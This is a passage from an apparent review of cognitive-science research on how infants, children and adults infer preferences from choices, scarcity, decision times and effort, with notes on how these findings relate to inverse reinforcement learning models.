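The model does worst on the box that held only discs. Squirrel had to take discs from it, so the choice gives no evidence of what Squirrel likes, and the model predicts that children will pick the disc one time in three. They picked it nearly half the time. The difference from chance isn't statistically significant and may mean nothing. But Lucas and colleagues also suggest that it arose because Squirrel could have left the box alone and done something else. When they added one unseen option to each choice in the model, the correlation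 rose to 0.95. If this explanation is right, the children were reasoning correctly from a larger set of options than the original model included, and their extra preference for the disc should disappear if the experimenter makes clear that Squirrel has to take something.

The model can also explain some results that don't involve boxes. Fawcett and Markson let two-year-olds choose between two hidden objects, each praised by a different adult. The children tended to choose the object praised by the adult who had shared their tastes, but not when the hidden objects belonged to a very different category from the earlier ones. Lucas and colleagues reproduce the general pattern, though the children's choices were more extreme than the model's probabilities.

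In another study, by Repacholi and Gopnik, an adult showed pleasure at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, and then held out a hand for food. Only 12.5% of the 14-month-olds' offers were broccoli, compared with 69% of the 18-month-olds' offers. Lucas and colleagues model this as a choice between two hypotheses, one in which everybody has the same tastes and one in which tastes differ. The first is simpler and explains a small amount of evidence well enough, but the second becomes more probable once the child has seen enough disagreement. Their simulations fit the change between the two ages. They also predict that infants with very little experience should at first become more likely to offer crackers, but the data show no sign of this. The mismatch is smaller if infants start out 90% sure that tastes are the same, though that figure is an assumption that nobody has measured.

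### Three explanations of the same five toys

Suppose a box contains 20 red toys and 80 blue ones, and a puppet takes out five reds in a row, putting each one back before taking the next. A child has at least three reasons to conclude that the puppet likes red.

Kushnir and colleagues suggest that children notice a departure from chance. If the puppet were grabbing toys at random, the probability of five reds would be

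0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about one in three thousand. With 80 red toys in the box, it would be 0.8⁵ = 0.328, and nobody would be surprised. Five reds from the mostly blue box therefore call for an explanation, and a preference for red is the obvious one.

This reasoning can show that the puppet has a preference without showing how strong it is. Hu, Lucas and colleagues (2015), in *Preschoolers' Understanding of Graded Preferences*, tested whether children also infer the strength. A duck puppet chose toy A over toy C five times out of five and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten, so it chose B more often but less consistently. Of 31 preschoolers, 25 said that the puppet liked A more than B. When the children chose between one of these toys and a new one for the puppet, 77% gave it A, 61% gave it B and 39% gave it C. Their answers followed the consistency of the puppet's choices, as the Boltzmann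 model predicts.

The result is evidence against the idea that children judge only whether choices are random, but weaker evidence against the idea that they judge how far choices depart from chance. A puppet choosing at random would take A five times out of five with probability 0.031, and B at least seven times out of ten with probability 0.17. The choices of A depart further from chance, so a child who ranked the toys by how non-random the choices looked would also have put A first.

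Preschoolers may not be able to do this sort of calculation. In *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?*, three- and four-year-olds did no better than chance when they had to use the contents of boxes to judge which sample was more likely to suit them. In an easier version that didn't depend on proportions, 71% chose correctly. This is evidence against explicit calculation, whatever the formula. Children might still respond to proportions when they watch a person choose, even if they can't use them to make a bet. Lucas and colleagues avoid this problem by claiming only that children's inferences come close to good ones, not that children follow a particular procedure to reach them.

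### Scarcity as an equivalent of cost

The Boltzmann model gives a different reason. Let each of the 100 toys be an option, with r as the reward of a red toy, b as the reward of a blue one and β = 1. Taking any toy costs the same, so cost cancels out. The denominator is the same for both colours, and the odds of red are

P(red) / P(blue) = 20 · exp(r) / (80 · exp(b))

Taking the logarithm gives

ln [P(red) / P(blue)] = (r − b) − ln 4

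and ln 4 is 1.386. This has the same form as the equation for the restaurants, with scarcity in the place of the longer bus ride. A puppet that takes red half the time from this box must value red 1.386 more than blue, just as if each red toy carried an extra charge of 1.386. A puppet that takes red 20% of the time is indifferent to colour.

In units of reward, the penalty for scarcity is ln 4 divided by the consistency parameter β. It falls to 0.28 when β is 5 and to zero for a perfectly consistent puppet, which would take a red toy every time if it liked red even slightly better, however many blue ones there were. Scarcity acts like a penalty in this model only because the puppet's choices are noisy, and noise leads to a blue choice more often when there are more blue toys.

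Suppose the noise comes from a hidden extra value on each toy, as in the economists' account. The best of the 80 blue extras is then on average 1.386 higher than the best of the 20 red ones, so blue starts with an advantage. This makes sense for apples, since a larger pile probably contains a riper one. It makes less sense for identical plastic discs, unless the hidden extra is something like being close to the puppet's hand.

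The effect also depends on how the observer divides up the options. If the puppet first chooses between red and blue and then takes any toy of that colour, there are two options, and the log-odds are r − b, without the ln 4 term. Five red choices then support the same conclusion whether the box holds 20 red toys or 80. A programmer who gives an IRL system two actions, "take red" and "take blue", will get an answer that ignores the composition of the box, while one who lists all 100 toys will get an answer like the children's. The inference method is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the list of options. Neither list is obviously better in general, and some models for robots are designed to discount options that resemble each other.

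### The cost of looking

A rare toy may also take longer to find. Jara-Ettinger, Sun, Schulz and Tenenbaum (2018) proposed that an assumption that people act efficiently is enough to explain the toy-box effect. The calculation here is a separate illustration and uses none of their data.

Suppose the puppet reaches in without looking, puts back any toy of the wrong colour, and tries again. Finding a red toy takes 1 / 0.2 = 5 draws on average, and finding a blue one takes 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. If each draw takes 0.5 units of effort, red takes 2.5 units and blue takes 0.625, a difference of 1.875. An observer adds this difference back when estimating how much the puppet values red, just as they would add back the fare to a distant restaurant. A puppet with no preference could keep the first toy it touched, so holding out for red takes four extra draws on average. In a box with 80 reds, it takes only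 a quarter of a draw extra, and a puppet that hardly cared might do it.

Unlike the penalty in the Boltzmann model, the effort of searching doesn't shrink as the chooser becomes more consistent. It also doesn't depend on whether the observer counts toys or colours, because even with only two options, looking for red and looking for blue, one can take more effort than the other.

The weakness of this explanation is that the children didn't see any searching. Squirrel looked into the box and took out a disc every time, and never threw a flower back. Balakrishnan (2012), in *Five-Year-Old Children Integrate Jointly Across Probabilistic and Social Domains When Inferring Preferences*, describes a similar procedure in more detail. In that study, 64 children aged three to five watched a puppet armadillo take five toys of either the rare or the common kind from a jar that held the two kinds in a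 ratio of 7 to 31. Each draw lasted three to four seconds, during which the puppet made a show of digging around at random. It then said "yay!" or "yuck!". Balakrishnan concluded that the children used both the proportions and the exclamation, although the test for the exclamation fell short of significance (p = 0.10), with only 16 children in each condition. The puppet dug around for both rare and common toys, so if children were reasoning about search in a procedure like this, they would have had to assume the extra work without seeing it.

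The table below applies each explanation to three boxes of 100 toys, with five reds drawn from each. The last three columns give the most probable value of r − b when β is 1 and the prior for each colour has a variance of 2, the variance Lucas and colleagues used to plot their predictions.

| Red toys in the box | Probability of five reds by chance | r − b, counting single toys | r − b, counting two colours | r − b, with search at 0.5 a draw |
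|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00032 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 0.031 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 80 | 0.328 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

A model that counts two colours and includes no search cost can't explain why children's answers depend on the box. The remaining explanations all can. The model that counts single toys and the model that adds a search cost make nearly the same predictions, and lowering the search cost slightly, to 0.37 per draw, would make the predictions identical for all three boxes. Testing more children with boxes like these would not help to choose between the two models.

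### Putting the scarce toy within reach

A better experiment would keep the toy scarce but make it easy to get. One group of children could see a puppet in a ring of two red toys and eight blue ones, all visible and equally close to the puppet. Another group would see eight red toys and two blue ones. In both groups, the puppet would take five red toys, and the experimenter would replace each one as the puppet took it.

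Red would be just as scarce as in the box of 100, and five reds would be just as unlikely by chance, but the puppet would not have to search for them. If children reason about the effort of searching, they should be equally confident in both groups that the puppet likes red. If they respond to how unlikely the choices would be by chance, or treat every toy as a separate option, they should be more confident when red is scarce. Hiding the toys under lids would be less useful. Children might well infer a stronger liking for a toy that takes effort to uncover, but so would a Boltzmann observer that accounts for effort, so the result would not show why scarcity matters when the effort is equal.

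If the effect survived in the ring, we would still need to test whether children look for departures from chance or assume Boltzmann choice. The earlier paper by Lucas and colleagues suggests giving children overwhelming evidence of a weak preference and more modest evidence of a strong one. The duck experiment came close, but ten choices of B or C were too few. Suppose instead that the puppet chose A over C five times out of five, and B over C sixteen times out of twenty. Random choice would produce at least sixteen Bs with probability 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the five As, so a child who looks for departures from chance should be surer that the puppet prefers B to C than that it prefers A to C. With the same prior as in the table, the Boltzmann model puts A about 2.1 above C and B only about 1.3 above it, so a child who reasons that way should still give the puppet A.

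Making the toy much rarer would also help separate the explanations. With five reds in a box of 100, the charge in the Boltzmann model rises to 2.9, but the penalty for extra searching, at 0.5 a draw, rises to 9.5. The usual question would not be sensitive enough to detect this difference, because children already choose the scarce toy 1.67 times out of two on average when it makes up 18% of the box. The experimenter could instead ask how far the puppet would walk for another one.

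## What adults conclude from chosen and rejected options

The toy-box experiments varied only the mix of toys and got just one or two answers from each child, but adults will answer many more questions. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) took the choice model that Lucas and colleagues had applied to children and tested it on 47 different choices. They compared it with an older account, in which people judge a choice by its surface features.

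### A deck of 47 choices

Each card in the experiment showed between one and five bags of candy and marked the bag that somebody had taken. The chosen bag always contained a target candy, X. Participants sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. The cards covered every distinct choice possible with up to five kinds of candy, under a few restrictions such as no duplicate bags. All the bags were in view, so participants didn't have to consider defaults or options the person hadn't thought of.

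Forty-three students sorted the deck with candy as the options. Another 42 sorted it with electric shocks to different parts of the body as the options, and judged how well each person seemed to tolerate shock X. Jern and colleagues excluded five students as outliers.

The model works as it did for the children, except that a bag's utility is the sum of the utilities of its contents, and the prior is that people like nearly all candy. It ranks the cards by the average utility of X that it infers from each choice. The model was not fitted to the participants' answers. For candy, the model's order and the participants' average order had a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical orders.

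### Why rejecting more is stronger evidence

Jern and colleagues explain the model with a simpler version, in which each candy is worth either 1 or 2 and the observer starts out 40% sure that any given candy is worth 2. Suppose a woman takes a bag of X and leaves a bag of A. She would do this 64% of the time if X were worth 2 to her and 41% of the time if it were worth 1. Because the first figure is 1.57 times the second, seeing her choice raises the observer's belief that X is worth 2 from 40% to 51%.

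Adding a bag of B, which she also leaves, gives her another option, so she is less likely to choose X either way, but the probability falls further if she likes X only mildly. The probabilities are now 46% and 25%, a ratio of 1.88, and the belief rises to 56%. Making the rejected options better has the same effect as adding more of them. The table shows the same calculation for two more cards from the deck, along with the average rank that participants gave each card, from 1 for the weakest evidence to 47 for the strongest.

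| Taken | Left behind | Probability if X is worth 2 | Probability if X is worth 1 | Belief that X is worth 2 | Participants' average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, A, B and C | D | 98.7% | 96.7% | 40.5% | 12.6 |
| X | A | 64% | 41% | 51% | 30.5 |
| X | A; B | 46% | 25% | 56% | 37.7 |
| X | one bag of A, B, C and D | 3.9% | 1.5% | 63% | 44.4 |

Almost anyone would take four candies over one, so the first choice barely changes the observer's belief. The last choice provides nearly the strongest evidence a single decision can in this version, because the ratio can't exceed 2.72 (the exponential of 1) and the belief can't pass 64%, however good the rejected bags are.

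These cards also bear on whether people infer preferences from departures from chance, one explanation of the toy-box results. Jern and colleagues ranked the cards by how improbable each choice was, averaged over all possible tastes. The correlation for candy dropped to 0.74. This ranking was clearly wrong about a card with four bags that all contained X. Any particular bag was an unlikely pick, but the person would get X whichever bag they chose, and participants ranked the card near the bottom.

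An observer could avoid that error by considering how likely a random grab was to include X. But adults, at least, seem to consider how good the rejected options were. Participants ranked the card where the other bag held one candy 14 places apart from the card where it held four, even though a random grab would produce X half the time in both cases.

The Boltzmann formula is not the only one that fits the candy rankings. A rule that makes the probability of taking a bag directly proportional to its utility had a correlation of 0.96. For shocks, however, a version of that rule had a correlation of only 0.71, compared with 0.90 for the Boltzmann model.

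Participants also departed slightly from the model, in a way that is not apparent from the high correlation. In the model, candies shared by every bag add the same amount to each total and cancel out. Yet when Jern and colleagues added two shared candies to each bag in the choice of X over A and B, the average rank fell from 37.7 to 33.0. Participants may have doubted that a mixed bag is worth the sum of its contents. Jern and colleagues point out that some foods are better together, such as chips and salsa, and others are worse, such as ice cream and tomatoes.

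### The rival that adds up features

Social psychologists had long described these inferences as rules about the features of a choice. Jones and Davis, for example, proposed in their 1965 correspondent inference theory that a choice is more revealing if the chosen option has something the others lack. Jern and colleagues built a rival model of this kind from ten features, including the number of items taken, the number of items rejected and whether X appeared in every option. They used linear regression to give each feature a weight and predicted a card's rank from the weighted sum.

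For candy, the regression did not beat the choice model, even with all ten features and weights fitted to the rankings it was predicting. It did worse on cards left out of the fitting, where its correlation averaged 0.77 over 500 random splits of the deck, compared with 0.98 for the choice model. A version that penalised large weights to reduce overfitting reached 0.85.

The rival model did much better with shocks. Two features were enough to beat the choice model on the average rankings, and one was enough on the individual rankings of 21 of the 39 participants. On cards held back for testing, the penalised regression and the choice model nearly tied, averaging 0.88 and 0.90.

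One reason is that "tolerates shock X" has two meanings. Someone who accepts four shocks, including X, to avoid a single different one must find all four fairly bearable, but X needn't be the most bearable of them. The card showing this choice ranks as the strongest evidence in the deck if the model uses the utility of X, but is among the weaker cards if the model uses the probability that X is the best of the five shocks. Participants gave the card an average rank of 28.5, but they disagreed. The rankings of ten participants closely matched the utility version of the model, and those of 13 matched the probability version. The other 16 matched neither well or were too idiosyncratic to group.

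Some participants may also have counted features. Nearly everyone would take one shock instead of four, so the model treats that choice as no evidence about X. Participants gave it an average rank of 23.5, well above the cards on which the person had no choice. Someone who counted the rejected items would rank it this way, and the number of rejected items helped predict the choice model's errors with shocks.

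The rival account's main weakness is that someone has to think of the features. Jern and colleagues came up with most of theirs by brainstorming. When they replaced candy with shocks, they had to reverse the meaning of several features, whereas in the choice model they only changed the centre of the prior from 4 to −4. The 21 participants also did not share one shortcut, since the best single feature differed among them.

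In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning* (2011), Jern, Lucas and Kemp called the feature-based approach psychologically implausible because it needed so many features. By 2017 they wrote that their analyses did not discredit it. The later conclusion seems right, given the results for shocks. The 2011 paper reports the same numbers of participants and exclusions as the 2017 paper, so it almost certainly describes the same data and shouldn't count as a second experiment.

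### When two rules conflict

Feature rules also need a way to settle conflicts. In 1974, the psychologist Newtson tested two of them. A choice is better evidence that someone likes X under the first rule if the chosen option has fewer other attractions, and under the second if the rejected options have more. His participants read about two people who each chose to babysit for a professor instead of going to the beach or filling in at the library, and judged which was more ingratiating. When the rules pointed in opposite directions, Newtson's theory made no prediction.

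Jern and colleagues repeated Newtson's six comparisons using candy and added two of their own. They asked 160 people online, 20 for each comparison, which of two choosers liked X more. In all eight comparisons, participants' average judgment went in the direction the model predicted. In the comparison where the rules conflict, Lee takes a bag containing X and A and leaves two bags of two candies each, while Rachel takes a bag containing only X and leaves two bags of one candy each. Participants thought Rachel liked X more, as Newtson's participants had in the equivalent case.

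If candies are worth either 1 or 2, the Boltzmann calculation gives a 55.6% probability that X is worth 2 to Rachel and a 54.5% probability that it is worth 2 to Lee. The difference is small but in the right direction, and the calculation doesn't require deciding in advance which rule should carry more weight. The groups were too small to show whether the strength of people's judgements also followed the model.

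### People expect others to be inconsistent

A model in which everyone always takes the best option makes nearly the same predictions as the Boltzmann model for the experiments so far. Jern and colleagues therefore showed 30 people eight pairs of choices that would be equally informative if the choosers never erred. In some pairs, one person took a bag once and another took the same bag several times. Someone who never erred would take that bag every time, so the repetitions would add no information. Participants treated them as extra evidence, and in all eight pairs they favoured the choice that is stronger evidence under the Boltzmann model.

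Some choices in this experiment included identical copies of a rejected bag. The Boltzmann model counts each copy as a separate option, just as it counted each toy in Squirrel's box, and participants' answers again shifted in the direction the model predicts. This hints that scarcity may matter to adults even when nobody has to search.

Counting identical options separately can mislead, though. If a commuter drives to work when she could take a red bus, adding an identical blue bus shouldn't strengthen the evidence that she loves her car, but under the model it would.

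People also don't necessarily expect the same amount of noise in every decision. Jern and colleagues doubt that anyone would expect a person to waver when choosing between $10 and $20. An IRL system that uses one value of β for every decision can't capture this difference in expected noise.

### How long the decision took

The choice models described so far use the options a person chose and rejected. Human observers can also see hesitation. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a friend who instantly picks a film over a hike, but picks a film over a museum only after a long pause. Her choices show that she likes films best. The pause suggests that she likes museums more than hiking, although she never chose between them.

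Gates and colleagues model this with the drift diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions. The person accumulates noisy evidence about which of two options is better and chooses once the evidence reaches a threshold. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate proportional to the difference in utility, so close decisions tend to be slow. A more cautious person has a higher threshold, which also slows the decision. Gates and colleagues assume that the observer knows this and uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's preferences from the choice and how long it took.

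In the first experiment, participants watched videos of someone who took 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds to choose between two bowls, then rated the strength of that person's preference from 0 (indifferent) to 50 (strongest). Across 415 participants, the rating fell by about 2.9 points for each extra second, from roughly 36 after three seconds to 19 after nine. About one participant in ten ignored the timing and always gave the highest rating.

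The second experiment tested the kind of inference in the museum example. Its 478 participants saw a person choose A over B in three seconds and A over C in nine, and then estimated how likely the person was to choose B or C. The choices alone don't show which of the two the person prefers. Participants put the probability of C at 58% on average. When the person had instead chosen B over A quickly and C over A slowly, they put the probability of B at about 65%. In two control conditions, where the choices alone were enough to rank B and C, they put the probability of the correct option at 72% and 75%. So people use timing, but they treat it as weaker evidence than a choice.

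An observer should also consider the chooser's mood, because a careless person may decide quickly without caring much. In three further experiments, with about 480 participants each, people inferred a stronger preference from faster decisions and from choosers described as careful. The model also predicts that speed matters more when the chooser is careful, but the evidence for this was poor (p = 0.08, 0.04 and 0.48). In the first of these experiments, some participants complained that the supposedly careless person in the video looked focused.

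### Inferring preferences from speed alone

Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, tested whether people could infer someone's social preferences without seeing their choices. They first recorded 16 people, called dictators, who repeatedly chose between two ways of splitting points with a stranger. Then 46 observers watched 12 decisions by each dictator and estimated that dictator's ideal split. For four of the dictators, each observer saw only the choices, for another four only the decision times, for another four both, and for the last four neither. Observers always saw the two splits on offer.

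Decision times can reveal a person's ideal split because a slow decision suggests that the two options are equally attractive. If the dictator in a dictator game is slow to choose between keeping 60% and 100% of the money, her ideal is probably to keep about 80%.

When observers saw only the decision times, their final estimates had a correlation of 0.41 with the dictators' true preferences. When they saw neither choices nor times, the correlation was 0.13, which could be chance, and they mostly relied on their own preferences. When they saw the choices, the correlation was 0.84, whether or not they also saw the times.

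This last result seems to conflict with Gates and colleagues, whose participants used timing as well as choices. The studies' designs may explain the difference. In the museum problem, the choices contain no information about the comparison the observer has to predict. Twelve choices between different splits already narrow down a dictator's ideal, so decision times add less. Bavard and colleagues also suggest that noise in the dictators' choices or the observers' judgements may have prevented further improvement.

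The researchers also picked the decisions to make learning easy, so everyday hesitation is probably less informative. Most of the decisions observers saw were either very fast or slow decisions between equally attractive splits, and none contradicted the dictator's overall preference.

Even so, observers who saw only decision times did much worse than an ideal Bayesian learner. A simpler rule described their estimates better. It sorts decisions into fast and slow, and moves the estimate towards the midpoint between the two splits after a slow one. A program with a good model of decision times could therefore learn more from them than people do.

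### Decision times in an IRL model

An IRL program could use this evidence by changing its likelihood. It would replace the probability of each action with the joint probability of the action and the time the person took to choose it:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) · Π p(aᵢ, tᵢ | Q(sᵢ, ·), k, θ)

Here aᵢ and tᵢ are the action and decision time at step i, k is how strongly the drift responds to a difference in value, and θ is the threshold. Π means the product over all recorded decisions. The rest of the program could work like Ramachandran and Amir's.

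If the program ignores decision times and uses only the probabilities of the two actions, the drift diffusion model reduces to the Boltzmann formula, with β equal to 2θk when the noise in the evidence has a variance of 1 per unit of time. Consistency therefore combines caution and sensitivity, which decision times help to separate. Suppose two women each choose coffee over tea 73% of the time, but one takes four times as long on average. In the drift diffusion model, the slower woman has twice the threshold and half the drift. If both women have the same k and noise, she prefers coffee half as strongly as the other woman does. The program still has to assume something about k, so decision times remove only part of the ambiguity about scale.

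Gates and colleagues note that their model could count as a form of IRL, but they test it only as an account of human observers. The basic drift diffusion model covers two options, so longer menus would need a related model. If habit starts someone's evidence close to one threshold, they may choose that option quickly without liking it much, and a program that assumes a neutral start will overestimate the preference. The program also needs a record of when the person started deciding, which is easy to get when two bowls appear on a table but much harder in a video of someone cooking dinner.

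## Effort as evidence: infants, children and adults watching costly actions

In the restaurant example, the better observer added back the cost of the bus ride before deciding what the woman liked. Infants seem to do something similar before they can walk. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (2017), Liu, Ullman and colleagues showed 80 infants an animated character that reached two goals equally often but worked harder for one of them. The infants then expected the character to prefer the goal it had worked harder for.

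### Two goals reached equally often

The goals were two other characters, here called Square and Triangle. In the first experiment, with 24 infants, Square or Triangle jumped and made a noise, the main character set off towards it, and a barrier fell in the way. The main character jumped over a low barrier to reach Square but turned back from a medium one. To reach Triangle, it jumped over the medium barrier but turned back from a tall one. After six such scenes, the main character stood on level ground, equally far from both, and went to one of them. Infants tend to look longer at events they didn't expect, and these infants looked for 28.4 seconds on average when the character chose Square and 21.8 seconds when it chose Triangle.

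The character approached each goal the same number of times, made the same pleased sound before every jump, and took the same time over each jump. An observer who counts visits gets a log-odds of zero, which gives no reason to expect either goal over the other. In the woman's diary, cost and frequency supported opposite conclusions, so an observer could go wrong by weighing them badly. Here the frequencies are equal, so a consistent expectation has to come from the barriers.

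The refusals also set upper limits on the rewards. Suppose the barriers cost 1, 2 and 3, and staying put has a utility of 0. If the character never makes mistakes, jumping at a cost of 1 and refusing at 2 means that the reward of reaching Square is between 1 and 2. By the same reasoning, the reward of reaching Triangle is between 2 and 3. Without the refusals, the observer would know only that Square is worth more than 1 and Triangle more than 2, and Square could be worth 10. With Boltzmann choice and a uniform prior over rewards, the most probable rewards are 1.5 and 2.5. A character with those rewards and a consistency parameter β of 1 would choose Triangle 73% of the time on level ground.

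### Simpler explanations of the infants' expectations

A higher jump is also longer and faster, so the infants might have responded to distance or speed. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with ramps of different steepness, which kept distance and speed equal. They ran it a third time with gaps of different widths, which removed the need to climb because all the jumps reached the same height.

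| Obstacle | Infants | What made it costlier | Looking time, less costly goal chosen | Looking time, costlier goal chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 24 | Height | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramp | 24 | Steepness | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gap | 32 | Width | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

No single experiment provides overwhelming evidence. The p-values were 0.019, 0.015 and 0.018, and the last two come from one-sided tests, so two-sided tests would roughly double those two values. But the effect was in the same direction in all three experiments, and the pooled result is much stronger (p < 0.001). Liu and colleagues also preregistered the gap experiment, including the direction of the effect. The same research team ran all three experiments, so none is an independent replication.

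An infant could still use a different cue each time, such as speed for barriers and gaps, and steepness for ramps. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, a review from the year before, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) had asked for experiments that set a path's length, straightness, duration and energy cost directly against each other. Liu and colleagues instead varied such features between experiments. To argue for a general idea of effort, they compared several computational models, and only one with abstract variables for both cost and reward could explain their results along with those of earlier infant studies. This is a good argument against the simpler models they tried, though there may be a better simple model.

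The medium obstacle suggests a simpler explanation. The character crossed it for Triangle but refused to cross it for Square, so an infant who remembered just those two scenes could infer the preference by recognising that the obstacles were the same, without trading effort against reward. A cleaner version of the experiment would use four sizes of obstacle, with the character crossing size 1 and refusing size 2 for Square, and crossing size 3 and refusing size 4 for Triangle. No obstacle would then appear with both goals, so the infant would have to know that size 3 is harder to cross than size 2.

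According to an older account, the teleological stance, infants expect an agent to move efficiently towards a goal without attributing any mental states to it. This explains why infants look longer when someone keeps hopping after the barrier has gone. But as Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain how agents select their goals. Efficiency alone doesn't easily explain the infants' expectation about Triangle, because the character can reach either goal equally efficiently on level ground.

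Liu and colleagues also leave open what "effort" means to a ten-month-old. It could be a physical idea, something like force applied over a distance, or a psychological one, like how tiring the jump feels. They don't settle where the ability comes from either. The infants couldn't jump barriers themselves, but they had lifted their arms against gravity and watched other people move.

### Children who reason about climbing

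Older children can answer questions, so researchers can test whether they separate cost from reward. *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2015) reports four experiments with 96 five- and six-year-olds. An earlier conference paper, *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2014), also describes four experiments with 96 children in total, so the two papers almost certainly cover the same children.

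In the first experiment, the puppet Ernie could easily climb a short box but got out of breath climbing a tall one. When a banana and a slice of watermelon were both on the short box, he chose the banana. When the banana was on the tall box and the watermelon on the short one, he chose the watermelon. He had taken each treat once, but 12 of 16 children said he liked the banana more (the treats' roles varied between children). A utility calculation gives the same answer. Ernie chose the banana when both treats took the same effort to reach, so he values it more, but not by enough to justify the harder climb.

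Another 16 children saw the treats beside the boxes instead of on top, so neither treat required climbing. Only seven of them picked the treat Ernie had taken when both were beside the short box. This suggests that the children in the main group weren't just picking the treat that moved. The main group's result differs from chance, but comparing its 12 out of 16 directly with 7 out of 16 gives p = 0.15 by Fisher's exact test, so the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

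The next experiment reversed the problem by having children infer ability from preferences and choices. Children learned that Cookie Monster liked cookies more than crackers, that Grover liked both equally, and that only one of them could climb the tall box. Both puppets took the cookie when both treats were on the short box. When the cookie was on the tall box, both took the cracker without trying to climb. Twelve of 16 children said that Cookie Monster was the one who couldn't climb. In a version with flowers, where Grover had the strong preference, 13 of 16 said it was Grover.

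Identical behaviour can point to a difference in ability when preferences differ. Suppose Cookie Monster values a cookie 3 units more than a cracker, and the extra effort of getting the cookie from the tall box subtracts 1 unit for a good climber and 10 for a poor one. With β at 1, Cookie Monster would take the cracker 12% of the time if he were the good climber. Grover, who doesn't care which treat he gets, would take it 73% of the time even if he climbed well. An observer who starts with even odds on which puppet is the poor climber, then sees both take the cracker, should be 86% sure that it is Cookie Monster.

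The other two experiments asked children to set up the test themselves. In one, children knew which treat a puppet preferred, and 14 of 16 put that treat on the tall box to find out whether the puppet could climb. If the favourite had been on the short box, the puppet would have taken it whether or not it could climb. But children might also have put the better treat higher up because that is where parents keep treats. So in the last experiment the treats were already in place and each puppet preferred a different one. Twelve of 16 children sent in the puppet whose favourite was on the tall box. They were choosing an informative environment, as some IRL algorithms do to narrow down a reward function.

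In each of these tasks, the experimenter told the children a lot about either the costs or the preferences. The 2014 paper leaves open whether children can infer both when they know neither, and whether they can judge degrees of ability.

### Inferring cost and reward together

Preferences are harder to infer when the observer knows neither how costly an action is for someone nor how much they value the outcome, as in the restaurant example, where the observer didn't know how much the woman minded distance. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that if Sally jumps over a wall to get a cookie, she may love cookies or just be good at jumping.

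The naive utility calculus treats this as a single Bayesian inference. The observer needs to know the layout of the scene, the available actions and the path the agent took. The observer also needs a prior for how rewarding each goal might be and how costly each action might be for this agent. A planning model supplies the likelihood, and Bayes' rule becomes

P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | R, C) · P(R, C)

where A is the agent's actions, R the rewards and C the costs. To judge the rewards alone, the observer adds up this posterior over all the possible costs.

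Suppose two men walk across a park to buy coffee from a distant kiosk, although walking to a nearby one would have cost them 1. The dry path to the distant kiosk costs 6. A short cut across a muddy field costs 2 for someone who doesn't mind mud and 10 for someone who hates it. The first man takes the path and the second takes the field. For each man, the observer starts with even odds on whether he hates mud, and even odds on whether he values the distant kiosk's coffee 2 or 8 units more than the nearby kiosk's. β is again 1.

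The observer becomes 97% sure that the man on the path hates mud and 94% sure that he has the strong preference for the distant coffee. For the man in the field, the figures are 1% and 58%. The second man ruins his shoes, but his walk is much weaker evidence that he loves the coffee, because his route suggests that he didn't mind the mud much. An observer who assumes that everybody hates mud would be 95% sure of a strong preference in both cases.

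This works because both routes lead to the same coffee, so the reward cancels out when the observer compares them, just as distance cancelled out in the woman's second flat. The choice of route therefore gives information about cost, and the choice of kiosk then gives information about the reward. A model that records only which kiosk each man reached would leave out the information from his route.

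The 2015 conference paper *The naïve utility calculus: Joint inferences about the costs and rewards of actions* applies joint inference to agents moving through more complicated scenes. It reports that the joint model fitted people's quantitative judgements of costs and rewards better than simple goal-inference models did. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) offer an early model of goal inference in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*. The model assumes that an agent tends to act rationally towards some goal, given the obstacles in its way. The observer can then infer the goal and predict what the agent will do if the obstacles change.

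Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2014) wrote that earlier models of rational action based costs on the environment, such as the height of a wall, and gave every agent the same costs. If the rival models in the 2015 comparison did this too, they were at a serious disadvantage, because people were judging how costs differed. Outperforming them would then be good evidence that people allow for individual costs, but weaker evidence that people calculate a full joint posterior, since a rougher method could also allow for individual costs.

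### How the joint model differs from standard IRL

For a single scene, the joint model is Bayesian IRL with utility split into a reward for the state reached and a cost for the action taken. An algorithm that inferred only total utility could predict behaviour just as well until the situation changed, as in the restaurant example. If Ernie gets a ladder, an observer who knows both the reward and the cost can lower the cost of climbing without changing how much they think he likes bananas.

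The model also includes general knowledge about how people vary. In their review, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say that some aspects of cost and reward are the same for everyone, such as that a long walk costs more than a short one and that two cookies are better than one, but the size of these differences depends on the person. A programmer could give an IRL system the same knowledge through its prior, so this doesn't require a different kind of inference.

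Later versions of the naïve utility calculus go further than the usual IRL algorithms. *The Naïve Utility Calculus as a unified, quantitative framework for action understanding* (Jara-Ettinger, Schulz and Tenenbaum, 2020) gives a formal account that distinguishes desires, goals and intentions, and covers scenes with several objects and several episodes of action. For example, a woman might like both bread and flowers, adopt the goal of buying only bread today, and intend to pass the bank on the way. A designer could add these distinctions to an IRL system as extra layers above the planner. According to the abstract, the model predicts people's inferences about costs and rewards "with quantitative accuracy".

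The assumption that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding can be wrong. A woman who runs five laps of a park stops where she started, so an observer who holds to this assumption must invent a reason for her to value being at the finishing point. In the review, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that people start with this assumption because it usually works, and consider enjoyment of the activity itself when it doesn't. The naive utility calculus is meant to describe how people think others choose, which may differ from how others actually choose. An observer whose inferences match human judgement may therefore still be wrong about what the agent wants.

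### When the cost is danger

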